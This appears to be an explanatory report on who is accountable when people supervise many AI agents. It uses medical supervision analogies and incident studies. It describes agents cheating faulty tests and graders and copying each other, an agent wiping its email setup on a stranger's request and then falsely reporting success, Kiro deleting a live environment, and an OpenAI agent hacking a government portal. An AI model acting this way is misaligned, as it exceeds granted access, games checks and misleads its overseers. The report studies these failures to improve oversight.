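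The difference between 5.06% and 5.25% is small enough that slightly sicker patients could explain it. The larger difference is harder to dismiss, partly because the rate rises with each step up in workload. Kheterpal, the study's senior author, acknowledged in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* that other researchers still need to replicate the study.

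A related study of surgeons suggests that a safe workload depends on the patient. *Association of overlapping surgery with perioperative outcomes* (2019) found no significant difference overall in deaths or complications when one operation overlapped with another. But among patients already at high risk, 5.8% died after overlapping surgery, compared with 4.7% after non-overlapping surgery.

### When two rooms need the same doctor

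An anaesthesiologist can easily cover several uneventful operations, but has difficulty when two patients need attention at the same moment. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, point out that how many rooms one doctor can cover depends on how often critical moments coincide and on whether a colleague can step in.

Suppose one anaesthesiologist supervises several operating rooms, and each operation needs the anaesthesiologist for 10% of its length, at random times. With two rooms, both need the anaesthesiologist at once 1% of the time. With four rooms, at least two do 5.2% of the time, about five times as often. In practice the times cluster because hospitals start many operations first thing in the morning. Epstein and Dexter cite a simulation in which critical moments peaked during those first cases.

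The owner of several AI agents could face a similar peak. If thirty agents start at 9 a.m. and each needs an approval after about twenty minutes, the owner gets thirty requests around 9.20, even though the day's total looks manageable. An owner who approves them all quickly to keep the work moving is supervising very little.

Medicare limits how many operations an anaesthesiologist can direct at once and specifies what the doctor must do in each. According to *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, a guide from the Medicare claims processor Noridian, a doctor can bill for "medical direction" of at most four cases at once. The doctor must examine each patient beforehand, prescribe the anaesthesia plan, and take part in the procedure, including when the patient loses consciousness and wakes up. The doctor must also make sure that qualified staff do the rest, monitor the patient frequently, stay close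 enough to treat emergencies, and provide any care the patient needs afterwards. A doctor overseeing more than four cases at once must bill under a different category, "medical supervision".

The limit is lower for doctors supervising trainees. An earlier version of Noridian's guide allows a teaching anaesthesiologist no more than two concurrent cases with residents. The federal rule, as copied in FindLaw's *Conditions for payment*, also requires the doctor to document being present for the most demanding procedures. Under a 2018 policy from Children's Hospital Los Angeles, a doctor directing up to four cases ordinarily cannot treat other patients, except in a short emergency nearby.

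These are conditions for payment, so they do not show that four rooms are safe, and the results from Burns and colleagues suggest that harm may begin to rise before a doctor is supervising four. But they do prevent a hospital from counting a doctor as directing a case merely because the doctor's name is on the chart. The naming rules for AI agents seem to have no similar conditions. A company can make one employee the sponsor of 200 agents without stating which of their actions the employee has to see.

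### The fruit fly that stood in for the group

An anaesthesiologist knows what a dangerous blood pressure looks like, but the owner of an AI agent may find it much harder to tell good work from bad. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh observed this difficulty in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary research tasks. Their paper, *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), argues that effective oversight has four parts: knowing what the agent can and cannot do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works and intervening in time.

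They found that agent developers concentrate on intervention and, to some extent, control. It is easier to add a pause button or an approval prompt than to give people a usable account of what an agent has done. But someone who cannot follow the agent's work will not know when to pause it, and Entra's sponsors could have this problem.

In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to analyse videos of fruit flies filmed while a small light went on and off. Tracking software had already estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The agent was to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average each figure across all the flies. It produced a tidy file whose numbers fell within the permitted margin of error, and the researchers at first thought it had succeeded.

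When they reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, and the lead researcher described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have produced a wrong answer, and the file would have looked just as tidy.

Experts can sometimes catch errors much faster than they could by reading every step. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a simple graph of the two front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong. This check takes seconds but requires knowing how flies walk.

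The graph would not reveal every mistake. Some programming languages count video frames from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label shifts by one frame and the graph still looks plausible.

It is rarely practical for an owner to read everything a group of agents writes. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents had to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an owner would need about half an hour to read the log for that one question.

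The laboratory cases show that a bad method can go unnoticed when the result is correct, but not how often this happens. The researchers also chose tasks with known answers because they were testing the agents, whereas a company usually delegates a task without knowing the answer. Passi and Singh recommend that companies specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials, inspect its records and order it to repeat the work. They also want companies to treat oversight as part of someone's job instead of adding it to a full workload. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges asked much the same of hospitals that name responsible consultants.

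### Thirty agents and one hour

In a hypothetical example, one employee is the named owner of 30 agents. Each agent takes 40 consequential actions a day, such as sending a payment or changing a customer's record. Six of the 1,200 daily actions are harmful. The owner always recognises a harmful action when checking it, but each check takes two minutes, so checking all 1,200 actions would take 40 hours.

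Checking every action would take 40 hours a day. With one hour, the owner could check 30 actions, or 2.5% of the total. If those were chosen at random, the owner would catch an average of 0.15 harmful actions a day. On about 86% of days, the owner would find nothing wrong and might reasonably conclude that the agents were doing well.

Now suppose software flags 120 suspicious actions, including five of the six harmful ones. If the owner spends the hour reviewing a random 30 of the flagged actions, the average number of harmful actions they catch rises to 1.25.

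| Method | Owner's time per day | Harmful actions caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 40 hours | 6 |
| Check 30 actions at random | 1 hour | 0.15 |
| Check 30 of the 120 flagged actions | 1 hour | 1.25 |
| Check all 120 flagged actions | 4 hours | 5 |

The filter makes the hour more than eight times as productive, but nearly five of the six harmful actions still get through. To catch the five that the software flags, the company would have to give the owner four hours a day or reduce the number of agents. At four flagged actions per agent, one hour is enough for only seven of the thirty agents.

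It is optimistic to assume that the owner always recognises a harmful action. Of the 120 flagged actions, 115 are harmless, so the owner would see 23 false alarms for every real one. The Houston clinicians' experience with alerts suggests that people in this position start to miss things. If the owner overlooked one harmful action in five, they would catch only one a day in that hour.

Two minutes may also be too short. That could be enough time to compare a payment with an invoice, but not to discover that an analysis of a group of flies used only one fly. If each check meant reading a log as long as the one about presidents' birthplaces, the owner would finish two checks an hour.

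Random checks are still useful alongside the filter because they are the only way to discover what it misses. One of the 1,080 unflagged actions is harmful, so an owner who checked 30 of them a day would take about 36 days, on average, to find an example. The company could then improve the filter, but the checks would take the owner a second hour every day.

A company could also reserve the owner's time for irreversible actions. The agent would wait for the owner's approval before deleting a record or sending money, and the owner would review draft emails and reversible edits later. Removing permissions the agent doesn't need saves even more time, since nobody has to check an action the agent can't take.

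No study has established how many agents one person can supervise safely. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind, compares the question to a manager's span of control, the number of people one manager can effectively manage. The researchers expect the answer to depend on how complex and critical the tasks are and how reliable the agents are. The anaesthesia ratio can't simply be applied to agents, because each operating room has a trained person in it who can call for help.

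### Requests the owner never sees

The thirty-agent example assumes every action reaches a list the owner can read. An agent may also take instructions from people the owner has never approved, or pass work to other agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents their own email accounts, long-term memory, and the freedom to run commands on virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

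One of the researchers asked an agent she did not own to keep a secret and emailed it a fictional password. The agent revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting emails. She kept pressing, and eventually it suggested resetting its entire email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this, and approved it again when the agent asked a second time.

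The agent then wiped the email software's configuration from its own machine, lost access to its mail, and reported that the secret was gone. But the owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. The paper's discussion later overstates the damage by describing the agent as having deleted the owner's "entire mail server". The mail survived, though the owner had to reinstall the software.

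The owner neither knew about the request nor approved it, and the agent's later report was false. Shapira and colleagues ask, without deciding, whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the software that ran the agent, or the company that trained the model. Thompson's test offers a partial answer. The owner could hardly have foreseen this particular request, but the team had invited twenty people to attack the agents, so ignorance is a weak excuse for letting any of them give orders.

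In another of their cases, a researcher got an agent to store a link to a set of rules that the researcher could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. The second agent's owner could have watched every instruction people gave it and still not known where the rules came from.

These were early systems, and Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures were possible, not to measure how common they are. Companies report similar worries. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in large companies and surveyed 370 executives. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software and benefits if companies are worried. One interviewee described how a company's agent might deal with an outside agent that connects to a fourth or fifth party without permission.

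Another interviewee, who worked in healthcare, worried about agents that run with their creator's access rights. If a doctor who can open patient records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who can't, the colleague can access the records through the agent. The doctor would be the obvious person to name as owner but might never learn what the colleague asked for.

The owner's instructions are also more likely to be lost in a long chain. Suppose the insurance broker's manager tells the first agent never to delete a record if the dates of birth differ, and each handoff to another agent preserves that condition nine times out of ten. After five handoffs, the condition survives only 59% of the time, so a good instruction may never reach the agent that deletes the records.

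### Stopping the chain, or paying for it

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of agents. At a set point, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. If the agent accepted liability, the user would not have to pursue an agent they had never heard of.

The broker could sensibly put a firebreak just before the deletions. It would work like a read-back to the manager, except that the third agent could not continue without approval.

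Each stop takes some of the owner's time, however. If thirty agents each stopped twice a day and each decision took five minutes, the owner would spend five hours a day on them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. They recommend interrupting people mainly when a task is critical or uncertain. They also warn against making a person in the chain a moral crumple zone.

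The other option is for the agent to accept liability, but an agent has no money to pay with unless somebody provides it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent deposit a financial stake in a neutral escrow before it starts work. The agent would lose the stake if the user successfully challenged the result.

Suppose an agent deposits $1,000 and then destroys records that cost $50,000 to restore. The user can collect the $1,000, but someone else, such as the company that runs the agent or an insurer, has to cover the other $49,000. An agent's promise to accept full liability is therefore only as reliable as the company behind it. Hospitals similarly pay for their nurses' negligence.

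Losing the stake might not make the agent more careful either. A person who loses $1,000 usually tries to avoid losing it again, but an agent will do so only if its training or instructions make it treat the loss as something to avoid. The stake is more likely to influence the company that provided it. Tomašev and colleagues would also keep a permanent record of an agent's reputation, so that other agents could refuse to work with it if it lost its good standing. But an operator might abandon a discredited identity and register a new one, and Tomašev and colleagues list false identities among the threats to such a system.

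The proposal would also make each agent answer for the work it passes on. If the first agent hires a second, and the second hires a third, the user could claim against the first, which could then claim against the second, and so on. Each agent would have to check the next one's work and keep signed proof that it did. The owner would not have to audit the whole chain, but the scheme relies on agents to notice each other's mistakes, and the proposal includes no experiment to show that they would.

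### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also learn bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, and automatic tests checked their code. One test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could submit honest code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed only to pass the faulty test.

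Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's earlier work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The accepted cheat seems to have acted as permission. Even without another agent's example, telling agents in one sentence that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68.

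Some agents cheated even when a vigilant reviewer had rejected the cheats they saw. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Nearly all the others were marked as rejected in the shared record, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The agents could learn from the rejected code how to pass the test, while honest code kept failing. An owner who finds a cheat should therefore reject it and remove it from the shared record.

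Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated from the start. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early on. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. *Agents of Chaos* describes a more natural case, in which one agent refused a researcher's suspicious request to move a file, learned that another agent had complied, and persuaded it to be more cautious.

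Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. The choice of model may therefore matter more than an extra hour of review. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The results come from programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating also did not always carry over to new work. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

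If cheating spreads in ordinary use, the owner of thirty agents has a harder task than estimated earlier. On the morning one agent invents a cheat, one of 1,200 actions is bad, and an hour of random checks has a 2.5% chance of finding it. Once other agents have copied the cheat into 60 actions, the chance of finding at least one rises to nearly 80%, but by then the damage is 60 times as large. A use-case owner like PwC's would have an advantage here over separate sponsors for each agent, because that owner would be responsible for the shared record.

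There is less evidence from outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents in which cheating seems to have spread through a message board. The agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged bad behaviour that had already begun. The foundation had no evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others.

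In another group, some agents did object to cheating, according to tbreak's summary of a September 2026 case study. The agents shared a library of useful methods while they worked on a set of mathematical proofs. They solved 37 problems honestly before one found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the trick helped clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents checked the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they could not stop the cheating. An owner who reviewed the work for an hour each afternoon would probably have been too late. A complaint could instead pause the shared library until the owner had reviewed the complaint, although one mistaken agent could then hold up all the others.

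## Amazon's "user error" explanation for an AI-related outage

In February 2026, Amazon told the Financial Times that "user error, not AI error" had caused an outage the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its division that rents computing services to other companies. The newspaper had attributed the outage to Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon uses in its own work and sells to customers.

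### What the two accounts agree on

According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and that Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the servers, software and settings the system runs on. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon responded in a public statement that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending on AWS, in one of AWS's 39 regions. GeekWire identifies the region as mainland China. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the outage and traced it to a "misconfigured role" (a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can use).

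Both sides accept that one AWS service failed, that an AI tool was involved and that somebody had too much access. They disagree about how much the tool mattered. Amazon called the tool's involvement a coincidence, whereas a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon did not mention the deletion in its statement and called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted.

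The employee spoke of "outages" because the newspaper had reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event took place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company disputed only where it happened.

TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage but never published it. The public therefore has to decide whether to believe anonymous employees or AWS, which sells the tool.

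### What the engineer could have prevented

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes. In this case, Kiro had the same permissions as the employee operating it, and a human error had made those permissions too broad.

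The "user" in "user error" could be the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever configured the role. Amazon did not say in its statement whether they were the same person.

| What allowed the outage | Who controlled it | What the engineer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro inherited its operator's permissions | The people at Amazon who decided how Kiro gets access | Probably little, apart from not using Kiro for this job |
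| The role allowed more than expected | Whoever configured it, possibly the engineer | Reported or corrected it, if they knew |
| The change went ahead without a second approval | AWS managers, who later made peer review mandatory | Asked a colleague to check the change |
| Kiro worked without intervention | The engineers using it | Watched it, and refused the deletion if Kiro asked |
| Staff were under pressure to use Kiro | Amazon's leaders | Kept Kiro to safer tasks |

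If the permissions were broader than anyone expected, the engineer may not have known that Kiro could delete a live system, and so may have had less reason to watch it closely. The engineer presumably had the authority to stop Kiro, but not to make a second approval compulsory across AWS. Nobody has said publicly how fast Kiro acted or what else the engineer was doing, so outsiders can't tell whether the engineer had time to step in.

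Whether "user error" is a fair description depends largely on whether Kiro requested authorisation before the deletion. If it did, and the engineer approved a plan to delete a live environment, the description is fair. If somebody had switched the request off, the fault lies at least partly with that person. One of the Financial Times's sources said the engineers let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention", which could mean either that they approved the plan carelessly or that Kiro never requested approval.

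According to Engadget, Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and tracked adoption closely. Gizmodo reports that the company also steered employees away from rival tools that many engineers preferred. The target may have made people more willing to try Kiro on riskier jobs, but an engineer could have met it by asking Kiro to draft code or explain an error message. None of the reports connects the target to the decision in December.

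### Access fault or convenient blame

Good reasons support Amazon's diagnosis. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, and correcting the role guards against deletion by either an engineer or Kiro. Amazon also doesn't blame people for every outage. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS failure disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and Amazon's own Alexa, and the company attributed it to a bug in its automation software. But Amazon had a stronger commercial reason to defend Kiro than that software, because it sells Kiro by monthly subscription.

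Even if any tool could have caused the outage, it does not follow that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error, but an agent did. Under Thompson's causal test, both the broad permissions and Kiro's decision contributed, because the outage would not have happened if either had been absent. The permissions might have stayed harmless for years if people alone had used them. To show that Kiro made no difference, Amazon would need to compare how often engineers and agents with similar access delete things they shouldn't, and it has not published such a comparison.

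*AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that nothing was misconfigured, because Amazon had chosen to give its agents an operator's full access without mandatory peer review. The Verge's report that Kiro normally needs two approvals counts against this. More likely, the approval rule existed but the broad permissions let Kiro get around it.

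After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production (the live systems that customers use). The blog treats this as an admission that the existing safeguards had failed. The change shows that a safeguard was missing or easy to bypass, but a company might sensibly make the same change after a purely human error.

Amazon was probably right that there was an access fault, and it corrected a cause that the engineer could not have corrected for the whole company, so "scapegoating" is the wrong word. But "user error" is still misleading, because Amazon's managers controlled most of the conditions of the failure. The phrase protects the product's reputation, as one would expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, and the driving experiments suggest that it may well persuade people. The engineer remained anonymous, however, and so avoided most of the kind of public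 blame that the operators at Three Mile Island received.

### The March outages and the disputed approval rule

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website, which is separate from AWS, had four serious incidents within a week in March 2026. NDTV, summarising internal documents obtained by Business Insider, gives figures for two of them. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, contributed to the incident. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage after someone changed a live system without following the formal documentation and approval process.

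An internal document for a meeting about the outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times and CNBC reported that someone removed those words before the meeting. Whoever removed them may have been trying to protect the AI tools or correcting a mistake.

In a second public statement, Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated page on an internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but added that its own systems had let the error do more damage than they should have. This explanation is fuller than the one it gave for December because it also covers the missing limit on the error's effects.

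The engineer could have checked the advice before following it. But keeping the wiki up to date was presumably someone else's job, and advice from an AI tool may not show how old its source is. Amazon wrote that it had updated its internal guidance, which helps the next engineer whether or not they use AI.

Reports conflict about whether Amazon also introduced a new approval rule. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, wrote in an email that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

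Yet the documents summarised by NDTV describe a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to have two people review their work before making any change, and had to record changes in an internal approval tool. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* also reports the reset, along with Amazon's narrower denial that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for every AI-assisted change.

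Most of this is consistent if the reset applied to all changes to the most important systems, however engineers made them. An engineer using AI would then need new approvals, but not because of the AI. The reported email is harder to reconcile with Amazon's denial, unless Treadwell proposed a rule that the company then dropped or narrowed.

The figures also support a rule for all critical changes over one for AI-assisted changes only. According to Amazon, at most one outage involved AI, and the documents link Q to the one on 2 March. Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders in the 5 March outage, which the narrower rule would not have prevented.

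Requiring two reviewers helps only if both review the code. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one anonymous opinion, but Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and new reviews take up the remaining employees' time. Each reviewer might also count on the other to read carefully, as some of the Houston clinicians may have done.

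### OpenAI's answer to the Medicare breach

OpenAI handled blame differently after one of its agents broke into an Australian government website. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending and was running on an internal model that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

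OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach later that month.

OpenAI did not point to a researcher who had set the task or configured the agent's access. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

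OpenAI may have been more forthcoming because it had to answer to the Australian parliament, the kind of forum Bovens has in mind. Parliament could question Kwon in public, and the government could threaten new laws. Amazon's December outage affected its own service and drew no customer inquiries, so the company could keep its report private and answer only the press.

The remedies were mostly changes that only the company could make. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gave agents stored copies of web pages instead. The company also said its improved monitoring would now detect such activity and alert staff urgently. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times,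 2026) reports that the company promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force.

### Whether naming someone mattered

Neither company publicly named the employee who had been running the agent, and neither needed to do so to fix the technical fault. Amazon did need to find out internally whose role was misconfigured.

Who had the authority to change the system mattered more. Treadwell could impose extra reviews on 335 systems, which no engineer running Kiro could have done. If Kiro had been registered under Microsoft's rules, its sponsor could have switched it off but could not have corrected its permissions.

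Naming people might have helped more with the warning to Australia. If OpenAI had known whom to call at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, its message would probably not have sat unread for a day and a half. But that would have removed only a small part of the delay. OpenAI sent the email 29 days after documenting the breach, and said it had waited so that it could investigate and give a full account. An employee named as responsible for such warnings under the same policy would have waited too. A deadline would have done more, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.
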